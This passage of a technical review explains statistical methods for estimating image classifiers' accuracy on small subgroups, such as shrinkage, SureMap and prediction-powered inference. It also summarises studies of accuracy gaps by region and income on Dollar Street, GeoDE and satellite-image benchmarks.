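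The same 60% result moves less when it comes from more images:

| Images in the slice | Weight on its own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.09 | 78% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 68% |
| 400 | 0.86 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 61% |

Shrinkage biases each estimate but reduces the typical error. For slices of 25 images, the raw accuracy has an average squared error of 64. Reporting 80% for every slice would give an average squared error of 25, the variance of the slices' true accuracies. The weighted average has an average squared error of 0.28² × 64 + 0.72² × 25, or about 18. The typical error, the square root of these figures, falls from 8 points for the raw accuracy to 4.2 for the weighted average.

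### Predicting a slice's accuracy from its attributes

The overall mean is a crude target for shrinkage. If a classifier does badly on photographs from villages and on photographs taken at night, an evaluator would expect it to do badly on village photographs taken at night, even with only six examples. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues makes this kind of prediction. It models each group's accuracy as a sum:

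accuracy = baseline + effect of each attribute + effect of other known factors + effect specific to the group

If the baseline is 85%, and villages lower it by 6 points and night by 9, the prediction for village photographs at night is 70%. Every village photograph in the test set helps to estimate the village effect, and every night photograph helps to estimate the night effect. The group-specific term allows the estimate for village photographs at night to be higher or lower than 70%.

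A program called a lasso chooses the effects by minimising

sum over groups of (prediction − raw accuracy)² / noise variance + λ × (sum of the sizes of the effects)

Dividing by the noise variance gives large groups more weight. The second term is a penalty that removes effects with little support in the data. As λ increases from zero, the predictions move from each group's raw accuracy toward a single figure for every group. The program tests different values of λ by fitting the model on nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth.

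Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of diabetes patients, to estimate how well a program predicted which patients would soon return to hospital. They used 42 indicators of which groups a patient belonged to: 4 for ethnicity, 4 for age, 2 for gender and 32 for the combinations. They added 7 other factors, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. The researchers treated results from 73,988 admissions as the truth, drew samples of 5,000 and compared several methods on six metrics.

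Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a related shrinkage method were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately, with the largest improvements in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best for these groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for larger ones. Averaged over all groups, the 95% intervals from structured regression and from separate estimates both contained the true value at close to the stated rate, but the structured regression intervals were up to 20% narrower. An older Bayesian method had the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

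Lasso estimates are deliberately biased. A simple bootstrap measures their variation but not their bias, so its intervals are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues used a method that selects the important effects with the lasso and then refits the model, penalizing only the effects that the lasso left out.

This study used no images, but Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a similar approach on about 30 image datasets in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They grouped similar images into clusters, drew 20 images from each, and estimated how accurate two versions of CLIP, which matches images with phrases, were on each cluster. One method predicted the accuracy from features such as image content and CLIP's confidence. Another adjusted the accuracy measured on the 20 images towards that prediction.

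The prediction alone did very badly on some datasets, such as handwritten digits, where CLIP's accuracy differed widely between clusters. Shrinkage put most of the weight on the raw accuracy there. It was always better than the prediction alone, but overall it performed only about as well as the raw accuracy. The gains were clearer on questions for language models, where shrinkage's average squared error was about 30% lower than the raw accuracy's. The clusters weren't countries or demographic groups, so the benefit for those slices is uncertain.

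### Using results from other users of the same model

Many organisations may buy the same classifier and test it on their own photographs. One might have only eight photographs of older women, while others have hundreds. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) showed how to combine the organisations' test results without sharing the underlying data. Each organisation supplies only its group averages, the number of examples in each group and an estimate of the noise.

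SureMap starts with a prior, an assumption about how the groups' true accuracies are likely to vary. With sex and age as the attributes, each group's accuracy is a default value plus four random shifts: one shared by all groups, one by groups of the same sex, one by groups of the same age, and one specific to the group. Each kind of shift has its own typical size. If the age shifts are large, results for older men strongly influence the estimate for older women. If the shifts specific to each group are very large, the estimates stay close to the raw results.

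The program finds these sizes with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, a formula that estimates a method's error without knowing the true values. In the simpler case of slices with 25 images, a weight of w on each slice's own data gives

estimated squared error = (1 − w)² × 89 + (2w − 1) × 64

where 89 is the observed variance and 64 is the noise. At w = 1, which keeps the raw accuracies, the formula gives 64. At w = 0, which gives every slice the overall mean, it gives 25. The minimum is about 18, at w = 0.28, so SURE arrives at the same weight as before. SureMap performs the same kind of minimisation over several sizes at once, which avoids having to set aside scarce data for tuning.

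When several organisations contribute, SureMap also uses their results to set the default value for each group. If the classifier does worse on older women for most of the other organisations, SureMap shrinks the result from the eight photographs towards a lower figure.

Khodak and colleagues first tested the version that uses one organisation's data. It beat all the competing methods, including structured regression, on diabetes records and on census data from which a language model predicted people's incomes. On speech recordings, it was about as good as an older shrinkage method.

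SureMap's estimates improved further when organisations shared results. In one test, the 50 "organisations" were American states and territories using the same income classifier. With a tenth of the data, SureMap reduced the error of the raw estimates in 48 of them, typically by half. Another test divided speech recordings into 20 sets, and SureMap cut the error in every set by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Results from one other organisation were enough to beat the best method without sharing. None of the datasets contained images, and in each test all the organisations measured the same kind of error. Companies that photograph or label objects differently might learn less from each other.

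### Adding machine-labelled images

An evaluator may have thousands of photographs from a small region but only enough money to have people label 100. A strong AI model could label the rest, and the evaluator could count how often the classifier's answers match those labels. But some of the labels will be wrong, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating machine labels as true makes false positives more common. The labelling model may also be less accurate on photographs from some regions, which could hide a real gap in the classifier's accuracy or create a false one.

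Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to correct the machine's errors:

estimate = machine's figure on the extra images + (human figure − machine's figure on the images people labelled)

Suppose a classifier's output matches the machine labels on 75% of 900 extra photographs. On another 100 photographs, which people also labelled, it matches the machine labels on 76% and the human labels on 66%. The machine labels overstate accuracy by 10 points on those 100, so the corrected accuracy estimate is 75 + (66 − 76) = 65%.

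The variance is

variance of the machine verdicts / number of extra images + variance of (human − machine) / number of human-labelled images

If the human and machine labels differ on 12 of the 100 photographs, the margin of error is 7.1 points, compared with 9.3 for the human labels alone. Adding the machine labels therefore reduces the margin as much as adding about 70 more human labels would. Better machine labels would reduce it further, because the second term shrinks as the two sets of labels agree more often.

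A tuned version multiplies the machine's figures by a number λ, so that poor machine labels count for less. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the machine labels are biased, and a well-chosen λ never gives a larger variance than human labels alone.

The evaluator has to estimate λ, which is hard to do with the little data in a small slice. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that the tuned method could do worse than human labels alone when there were few of them. In one test, which estimated how often a language model refuses requests, its error was up to 20% higher. The problem was worst when the machine gave nearly every item the same label. Pulling λ towards zero made the estimates about 10% more accurate than human labels alone in that test. Eyre and Madras left open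 what happens when the machine's accuracy differs between subgroups, which is a concern when evaluating slices. Correcting each slice with its own human labels avoids the bias these differences can cause, but leaves few labels for each correction.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses human labels from related tasks or subgroups to recalibrate machine-generated labels. In a large study with human annotators, this substantially narrowed the confidence intervals when human labels were scarce.

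Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combined machine labels with shrinkage and tested the method on photographs of galaxies. They divided the photographs into 122 subgroups and estimated the share of spiral galaxies in each, using human labels for a fifth of the images and a neural network's labels for the rest. Like a classifier's accuracy, the share of spirals is an average of yes-or-no answers.

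| Method | Typical error (points) | Subgroups with a better estimate than human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.6 | – |
| Machine labels alone | 8.5 | 17% |
| Machine labels corrected by human ones | 3.4 | 59% |
| The same, with λ tuned | 3.2 | 68% |
| Tuned, then shrunk towards the machine's figure | 3.0 | 67% |

Machine labels alone were much worse than human labels, but they became useful after being corrected with human labels. Shrinkage toward the network's figures helped only a little because those figures were a poor target.

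Another approach uses several classifiers that do the same job. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the classifiers' scores to estimate the probability of each possible label for an unlabelled example. They tested the method on classifiers that predict medical emergencies from hospital records, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. It reduced the error in subgroup results by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled examples alone. Across their main tests of accuracy, it reduced the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labelled examples, but only 1.6 with 100. They did not test it on images, and it could fail if all the classifiers make the same mistake, such as identifying a clay stove as a flowerpot.

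### Can shrinkage hide a failing group?

Shrinkage raises low results and lowers high ones, so the adjusted figures usually show smaller gaps. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates tend to understate disparity, which could make a system look fairer than it is.

Suppose an evaluator wants to find every group on which accuracy is below 70%, and each group has 25 images. With the weight of 0.28, the chances of a group falling below that line are:

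| True accuracy of the group | Raw figure below 70% | Adjusted figure below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 8% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost never |

The adjusted figures would miss most groups with a true accuracy of 60%. The raw figures would find most of them, but would also flag five or six of every 50 groups with a true accuracy of 80%. If true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, only about one group in 30,000 has a true accuracy as low as 60%, and nearly all the low results are due to chance. But a failing group may not belong on that curve, because a classifier might be about equally accurate on most groups and fail on one for a reason that affects no other.

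Shrinkage minimises the average error over all groups, so it may not improve the estimate for any particular one. In the galaxy test, the typical error fell by a third, but the estimates for about a third of the subgroups were no better than before. Fogliato and colleagues point out that their intervals have the same limitation, because they guarantee 95% coverage only on average across slices. With 20 slices, that guarantee would still hold if the intervals always contained the true value for 19 of them and never did for the other.

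One option is to report the raw and adjusted figures together, with both intervals and the number of images. In the original example, the raw accuracy of 60% has a 95% Wilson interval from 41% to 77%, while the adjusted 74% has an interval of about 66% to 83%. Readers can then see that the slice's own images suggest a problem and that the higher figure depends on the other slices. Which figure should guide a decision depends on the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm may only mean collecting more photographs, whereas missing a real failure in a pedestrian detector could lead to deaths.

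A second option is to check whether the assumptions fit the data. Herlihy and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether combinations of attributes explain results that the separate attributes don't. On speech recordings from 105 people, the test found such combined effects when they treated all 4,282 clips as independent, but not when they used one average per speaker. They also built four artificial datasets with known patterns. The test detected the one real combined effect, of age and race, but also reported one in a dataset where performance depended only on the number of diagnoses.

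Such checks are better at detecting a poor overall fit than at finding a single failing group. Under the example's assumptions, about one slice in 60 would score 60% or lower, so one such result among 50 slices wouldn't be suspicious. Five would suggest that accuracy varies more than the model allows, or that the model omits an important attribute.

When a single slice has low raw accuracy, the evaluator can collect more images for it. If the classifier were also 60% accurate on 100 new photographs, the weight on the slice's own data would rise from 0.28 to 0.66, and the adjusted estimate would fall from 74% to 67%.

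## What did the first tests by country, region and income find?

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers found that image classifiers were generally less accurate on photographs from Africa and parts of Asia than on those from Europe and North America, and less accurate on photographs taken in poor homes than in rich ones. The gaps ranged from about 7 to almost 40 percentage points, depending on how the researchers collected the images, divided them into groups and decided whether an answer was right.

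### Where the training photographs came from

In 2017, many developers trained classifiers on one of two free collections, ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, or Google's Open Images, with about 9 million. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated which countries the photographs came from, using the text around each image and information about its web address. They could estimate a country for about 2 million of the Open Images photographs and a smaller share of ImageNet's.

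| Share of the photographs with a known country | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 45% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images sample. The countries were inferred from web addresses, which are a rough guide to where a picture was taken, but the resulting errors are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. In 2026, Basu and colleagues used captions instead and found a similar imbalance in newer collections.

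An imbalance like this can also hide failures in testing. If ImageNet's test images come from the same mix of countries as the rest of the collection, a classifier that misclassified every photograph from India and China would lose only about three percentage points of overall accuracy.

### Bridegrooms in Hyderabad, Ethiopia and Pakistan

Shankar and colleagues then tested two classifiers of the same design, one trained on each collection, using pictures from places that the collections under-represented. They asked paid workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web that matched labels such as "bridegroom" and came from a community the workers identified with. They also gathered web pictures from 15 countries, using another classifier to pick out the ones that seemed to show bridegrooms, police officers, butchers or greengrocers.

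They compared the pictures by log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. The log-likelihood is −0.1 for a probability of 90% and −4.6 for 1%.

Both classifiers were much less confident in labelling the bridegroom images from the Hyderabad workers than those in the standard test sets. The one trained on ImageNet often labelled them as chain mail, a kind of armour, and sometimes as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment. In the comparison between countries, images of American bridegrooms clustered at the high-confidence end, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread across the whole range. For some other labels, the results differed little between countries.

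The study found that confidence varied by country for some labels, but it gave no accuracy figures for each country, so it can't show how many more mistakes a user in Pakistan would have seen. The size of the difference is also uncertain because of how the pictures were collected. If a classifier failed to recognise Pakistani bridegrooms during collection, the hardest pictures would be left out of the test, which would hide part of the gap. If it let in pictures of other people, the gap would look too large.

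### Dollar Street

Testing accuracy by income requires photographs from homes with recorded incomes. Anna Rosling Rönnlund of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that publishes statistics on global development, created Dollar Street, a public website of such photographs, to show how people live at different income levels. Researchers later used it to test classifiers. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) describe how the photographs were taken and present a version they prepared for machine learning.

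Gapminder used household surveys to decide what kinds of families to look for. Professional and volunteer photographers approached the families, often with a local helper, and spent up to a day in each home photographing items from a list of 289 topics, such as toothbrushes, stoves and toilets. The families gave written consent and were not paid, though a photographer could give them a small present.

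The "income" attached to each photograph is an estimate of consumption, based on what the family reported. It includes things the family didn't buy, such as rice it grew. Gapminder adjusts the monthly total for local prices and divides it by the number of "adult equivalents" in the home, counting each child as less than one adult. A household that consumes $900 worth of goods a month and counts as three adults has an income of $300.

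The 2022 version has 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries. The homes' monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, with a median of $685. The website is larger, and *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) counted 430 families in 66 countries on it.

Dollar Street is better suited to comparing incomes than countries. The average home supplied about 95 photographs, so the median country, with 407, has the equivalent of about four homes. India has 4,704 photographs, Somalia 52, Canada 45 and Australia none.

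The labels often describe what an object is used for. In a home where people clean their teeth with their fingers, a photograph of a hand can be labelled "toothbrush". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabelled the collection, gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable descriptions of the picture.

### Five cloud services and one open network

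DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook ran the first large test on Dollar Street in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They used an earlier version of the dataset that covered 264 homes in 54 countries. After dropping abstract topics such as "most loved item", they had 20,455 photographs of 117 kinds of object, room or scene.

In February 2019, they submitted the photographs to five commercial services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM. The sixth system was a ResNet-101, a standard network, trained on a public collection from the Chinese company Tencent. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 78.8%.

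Each service has its own list of labels, so a correct answer might not be identical to Dollar Street's label. The researchers therefore showed people each photograph with a system's five highest-ranked answers and asked whether any matched the label. This is top-5 accuracy with a human judge, who can accept "soap dispenser" for "soap". All the judges lived in the United States, which could have affected what they accepted, but the researchers looked at examples and thought the effect was very small.

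They sorted the photographs by household income into bins of about 2,372. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 points lower for photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500, and every system showed the same pattern. All six systems described one Nepalese family's soap as food. For a British family's soap, two systems included "soap dispenser" in their answers.

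The gap averaged 10 points, but it was small for some objects and very large for others. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the richest and poorest homes for beds, kitchens, toilets, stoves, refrigerators and several other labels.

Each home contributed about 77 photographs, so each income bin contained the equivalent of about 30 homes. If the intraclass correlation within a home were 0.1, the margin of error on the gap between two bins would be about 7 points. A gap of 10 points would still be statistically significant, but its size would be quite uncertain. The agreement between the six systems doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they were all tested on the same homes.

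The differences between countries were larger. DeVries and colleagues report that accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States, and about 15 points lower for Amazon's service. The figure for Somalia is especially uncertain. The later release has 52 Somali photographs. If the 2019 version had about as many, the margin of error on a 15-point gap would be about 12 points, even if every photograph came from a different home.

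Poorer homes are mostly in poorer countries, so differences between countries could explain a gap in accuracy by income. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India, the country with the most images. Accuracy still rose with income. Each income bin had only about 200 photographs, so this test is much weaker than the main one, but it suggests that country alone didn't explain the gap.

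### Accuracy by income on the released dataset

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2022. They tested seven networks trained on ImageNet that could answer only with its 1,000 categories. The researchers matched 96 Dollar Street topics to those categories, which left 21,536 photographs, and divided the homes into four income groups.

| Monthly income | Average top-5 accuracy of the seven networks |
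|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% |

Accuracy rose with income for all seven networks. In the poorest group, even the best of them barely exceeded 20%, according to IEEE Spectrum.

The gap of 39 points is about four times the one that DeVries and colleagues measured. The income groups can't explain the difference, since the poorest group now included homes with up to $200 a month, which should have made the gap smaller. The scoring is a more likely reason. In 2019, a person could accept any suitable answer, whereas in 2022 an answer counted only if it was the ImageNet category matched to the topic. Hall and colleagues later showed how much such matches can affect accuracy. A poor match lowers accuracy in every home, but especially where the objects look least like ImageNet's. The commercial services tested in 2019 may also have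 been better classifiers.

The researchers then trained one of the networks, a ResNet, further on 60% of the photographs. They kept all of a family's photographs in the same part of the data so that the network couldn't score well by recognising a kitchen from its training data. Its top-5 accuracy averaged 75.0% and was about the same in all four income groups. MLCommons, the non-profit that hosts the dataset, reports an accuracy of at least 70% at every income level.

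Part of this improvement probably came from learning how Dollar Street labels things. An accuracy of 75% would be almost 18 points above the original networks' average even in the richest homes, which look most like the pictures those networks were trained on. The result shows that the photographs from poor homes were clear enough to classify, but the retrained network might not do as well on photographs of poor homes taken by other people.

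### GeoDE: commissioned photographs from six regions

Dollar Street has few homes per country, and pictures from the web over-represent things people find worth posting. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, avoided both problems by paying people to take new photographs. More than 4,500 workers supplied 61,940 pictures of 40 object types, in roughly equal numbers from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. That is about 14 pictures per worker, compared with 95 per home in Dollar Street.

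The instructions removed many of the usual difficulties. Each picture had to be new and well lit, with a single object that filled at least a quarter of the frame and wasn't blurred or hidden. Workers could submit up to three pictures for a task, but each had to show a different object, not the same one from another angle. The company that recruited the workers checked every picture. Each picture cost $1.08, and the whole collection cost about $67,000, not counting the researchers' time.

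The researchers chose objects for GeoDE because they look different around the world. They found candidates by searching older collections for objects that a model recognised less well in a region it hadn't been trained on, and for objects whose region a model could guess from the picture. The regional gaps in GeoDE may therefore be larger than for a random selection of household objects.

Researchers tested CLIP and a simpler classifier trained on 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the same objects. The simpler classifier's test left out two kinds of object that ImageNet doesn't cover.

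| Region | CLIP | Classifier trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

Both did best on Europe and worst on Africa, with gaps of about 7 points. East Asia, which includes Japan and South Korea, was only slightly ahead of Africa, so a country's wealth can't fully explain the gaps.

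The gaps were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. To see which differences could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly divided each object's pictures at random into six groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, the actual result for at least one region fell outside the range that contained 95% of the random results. Since each object has six regional results, chance alone could produce about ten such objects. After a Bonferroni correction for testing 40 objects, 21 still had a region outside the range.

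The 7-point gap is smaller than the 15 to 20 points that DeVries and colleagues reported between countries, but the two tests cover different people. Most of GeoDE's African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Every contributor had a camera phone and could use the recruiting company's app, which excludes many homes at the bottom of Dollar Street's income scale. GeoDE's clear pictures of single objects are also easier to classify, and averaging over a region hides differences between its countries.

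### How commissioned photographs differ from web pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared GeoDE with GeoYFCC, a collection of Flickr images that other researchers had selected for geographic variety, although most of its countries are European. They compared how the images looked but didn't measure accuracy by region on GeoYFCC, so it is unknown whether the same classifiers would have had a larger or smaller regional gap on web pictures.

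A simple model could identify which of the two collections a picture came from 96.3% of the time. Some of that could be because the collections cover different objects and regions, but even pictures of the same object from the same region differed. GeoDE's stoves, for example, looked more used than ImageNet's. Dollar Street's pictures were more similar to GeoDE's than GeoYFCC's were, but a model could still tell Dollar Street and GeoDE apart 96.1% of the time.

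Researchers replaced 29,820 of the 38,353 ImageNet training pictures with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on separate GeoDE test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. It rose by 24 points in Africa but also by 20 points in Europe, so most of the gain seems to have come from learning what GeoDE pictures look like in general. The accuracy gap between the best and worst regions fell from 7.2 to 3.6 points.

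Dollar Street is a better test of how much of the new classifier's gain carries over. For the 13 kinds of object that appear in both collections, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves.

### Satellite images

Regional gaps also appear in satellite images, which aren't taken by people living in the places shown. WILDS is a set of tests for models that must work on data unlike their training data. In one test, a model must identify which of 62 uses a building or piece of land has, such as shopping mall or road bridge. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. They tested it on places it hadn't seen, using 11,327 images from the same years and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018.

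| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

On the older images, the classifier's accuracy for Africa was the second highest of the five regions. On the newer ones, it was more than 20 points lower than for any other region. Accuracy was only slightly lower on newer images from most other regions, so neither region nor year alone explains the result for Africa.

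To test whether newer African images are harder to classify, Koh and colleagues trained another network on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018. On the newer test images, its worst-region accuracy was 48.6% instead of 32.3%, and its aggregate accuracy was 57.4% instead of 53.0%. Much of the original gap came from using old training images, although the worst region was still almost 9 points below the aggregate.

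A shortage of training images from Africa isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Oceania had even fewer and its accuracy on the newer images was the highest of any region. Koh and colleagues suggest that Oceania's buildings and roads may look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. They also found that Africa had a different mix of land uses, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping when it arrived.

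*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested other models on the same task and reports that they also generally performed worst on Africa. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the images by country or smaller region instead of by continent, because places within a continent vary so much. Accuracy in some African countries could therefore be much lower than the continent's 32.3%.

### Later results on the satellite task

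Researchers have raised worst-region accuracy considerably since then. Choi, Lee and colleagues reached 51.8% on the newer images in *AutoFT* (2024), above every earlier entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They started with a large version of CLIP. Their program tried 500 ways of combining nine training objectives, trained with each for a few steps and scored the result on 1,000 images from 2013 to 2016. It then used the best combination for the full training run. The method uses some labels from later years to choose its settings, but not to train the network.

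Most of the improvement came from larger networks with better initial training. An earlier entry with a similarly sized network reached 46.1% with ordinary training, compared with 32.3% for the original network. The later methods added about 6 points.

The gap remains wide with smaller networks. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared several training methods on a ResNet-50. The WILDS team has kept the labelled images and metrics unchanged, so its results are comparable with earlier ones. Ordinary training reached 46.7% accuracy in aggregate and 30.7% in the worst region. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to classifiers trained on years whose images resemble the new ones, raised the aggregate to 50.2% but the worst region only to 31.5%. The worst-region gain is smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training, so the method may not have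 helped the worst region at all.

### What the aggregate figures concealed

The table compares the tests with enough figures to calculate both an average and a gap. For Dollar Street and GeoDE, the average weights each income group or region equally.

| Test | Average | Best slice | Worst slice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, seven networks (2022) | 38.6% | 57.4% (richest quarter) | 18.0% (poorest quarter) | 39.4 |
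| GeoDE, classifier trained on ImageNet | 66.9% | 69.9% (Europe) | 62.7% (Africa) | 7.2 |
| GeoDE, CLIP | 82.5% | 85.8% (Europe) | 78.7% (Africa) | 7.1 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 59.7% | 69.9% (Oceania) | 58.4% (Europe) | 11.5 |
| Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 53.0% | 59.1% (Oceania) | 32.3% (Africa) | 26.8 |

The average score on Dollar Street is about 20 points too high for the poorest homes and 19 points too low for the richest. On GeoDE, the average is within about 4 points of the score for every region. It mainly hides regional differences for individual objects, such as the 28-point gap between stoves in the Americas and stoves in East Asia.

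The average for the newer satellite images is close to the accuracy in Asia, Europe and the Americas because those regions supply most of the images. Judging from the regional figures, Africa supplies roughly one in nine of the test images. Raising its accuracy from 32.3% to about 56%, the level in those three regions, would increase the average by less than 3 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have little reason to try.

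Dividing the images by region doesn't always reveal such a problem. An evaluator with only the satellite images from 2002 to 2013 would have found that the classifier did worst in Europe, and would have seen no sign that it would fail on two out of three African images a few years later.

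## Have newer models closed the gap between regions?

Newer models are more accurate in every region, but gaps remain. On GeoDE's clear photographs of single objects, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa has fallen from about 7 percentage points to about 3. On Dollar Street, which includes very poor homes, a large model trained on 100 billion captioned images was still 32 points less accurate for the poorest quarter of homes than for the richest. Neither gap has clearly narrowed when measured as a ratio of error rates.

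### Ninety-eight models compared in 2023

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether models with better ImageNet scores were also better at recognizing objects from around the world. The 98 models ranged from small networks trained on ImageNet to versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned images. They were tested on ImageNet, Dollar Street, GeoDE and several standard test sets that make recognition harder, for example by using sketches or objects photographed against unusual backgrounds.

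For each test set, Richards and colleagues plotted models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. For each point gained on ImageNet, models gained 0.53 points on Dollar Street, 1.18 on a fresh set of ImageNet-style photographs, and an average of 1.44 on the harder sets. Progress on the standard tests was therefore 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as on Dollar Street, which they summarise as 2.5 times.

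Some of that difference may come from imperfect matches between Dollar Street's labels and ImageNet's categories, such as "day bed" for "bed", which lower the scores of networks trained on ImageNet. The CLIP models could use Dollar Street's own labels, so comparisons between older and newer models mix two ways of scoring.

### Did the gap really triple?

The researchers measured the regional gap as top-1 accuracy in Europe minus top-1 accuracy in Africa. For the best CLIP model, this gap was 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. The Dollar Street gap grew from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa.

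A weak model can't have a large gap in percentage points. If it is right on only 10% of European photographs, it can be at most 10 points worse on African ones. The ratio of error rates doesn't have this limit:

Africa's error rate / Europe's error rate = 1 + gap / Europe's error rate

As the models improved, the gap grew and Europe's error rate fell, so the ratio of Africa's error rate to Europe's must have risen. The disparity might not have grown if the evaluator had used the ratio of correct-answer rates instead. Suppose a weak model is right on 15% of European photographs and a strong one on 50%. With the gaps above, they would be right on 9.6% and 30.9% of African photographs. The error ratio would rise from 1.06 to 1.38, but both models would be right about 0.6 times as often on African photographs as on European ones.

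The tripling also depends on using the weakest models as the baseline. ResNets, an older family of networks, had average gaps of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model's gap was 17% larger than the ResNet average on Dollar Street and 30% larger on GeoDE. Across all 98 models, better ImageNet accuracy didn't predict a larger or smaller gap on GeoDE.

Differences in income explain some of the gap on Dollar Street, but probably not all of it. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the study, compared European and African homes in the same income quartile. One version of CLIP was less accurate for African homes by 6.6 points in one quartile and 8.7 points in another.

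### Retraining on photographs from more places

Several common ways of making networks more robust did little to narrow the regional gap. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a gap of 15.2 points on Dollar Street, and five variants had gaps between 13.5 and 16.2. Only AugMix narrowed the gap on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, by 0.9 and 1.9 points. Larger networks and training sets didn't narrow it either, though the results varied too much to establish a trend. DINOv2, a mid-sized model trained on automatically selected data, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large.

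The researchers had more success with retraining a network's last layer, which turns the features found by earlier layers into a score for each category. They retrained this layer of a ViT on Dollar Street photographs and left the rest of the network unchanged. The expanded paper reports the result twice, once in its main experiment and once in a series that varied the number of training photographs:

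| | Before retraining | Main experiment | Repeat with all training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Dollar Street gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points | 1.8 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| GeoDE gap | 4.9 points | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |

The two experiments gave consistent results for accuracy but not for the gaps. Retraining on Dollar Street removed two-thirds of the gap on GeoDE in the first experiment but hardly any in the second. There is better evidence that retraining narrows the gap on Dollar Street itself, where using as little as 5% of the training photographs cut it to 9.2 points. But much of the rise in accuracy must come from learning Dollar Street's labels, as in the 2022 experiment by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues.

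Richards and colleagues tested more directly whether the origin of the training photographs matters. They retrained a ViT several times on Dollar Street photographs, keeping the number of photographs fixed but raising the share from Europe and the Americas from half to all. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled, which is good evidence that an unbalanced training set can widen the gap, at least when a network learns from a small collection.

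### Training only on English captions

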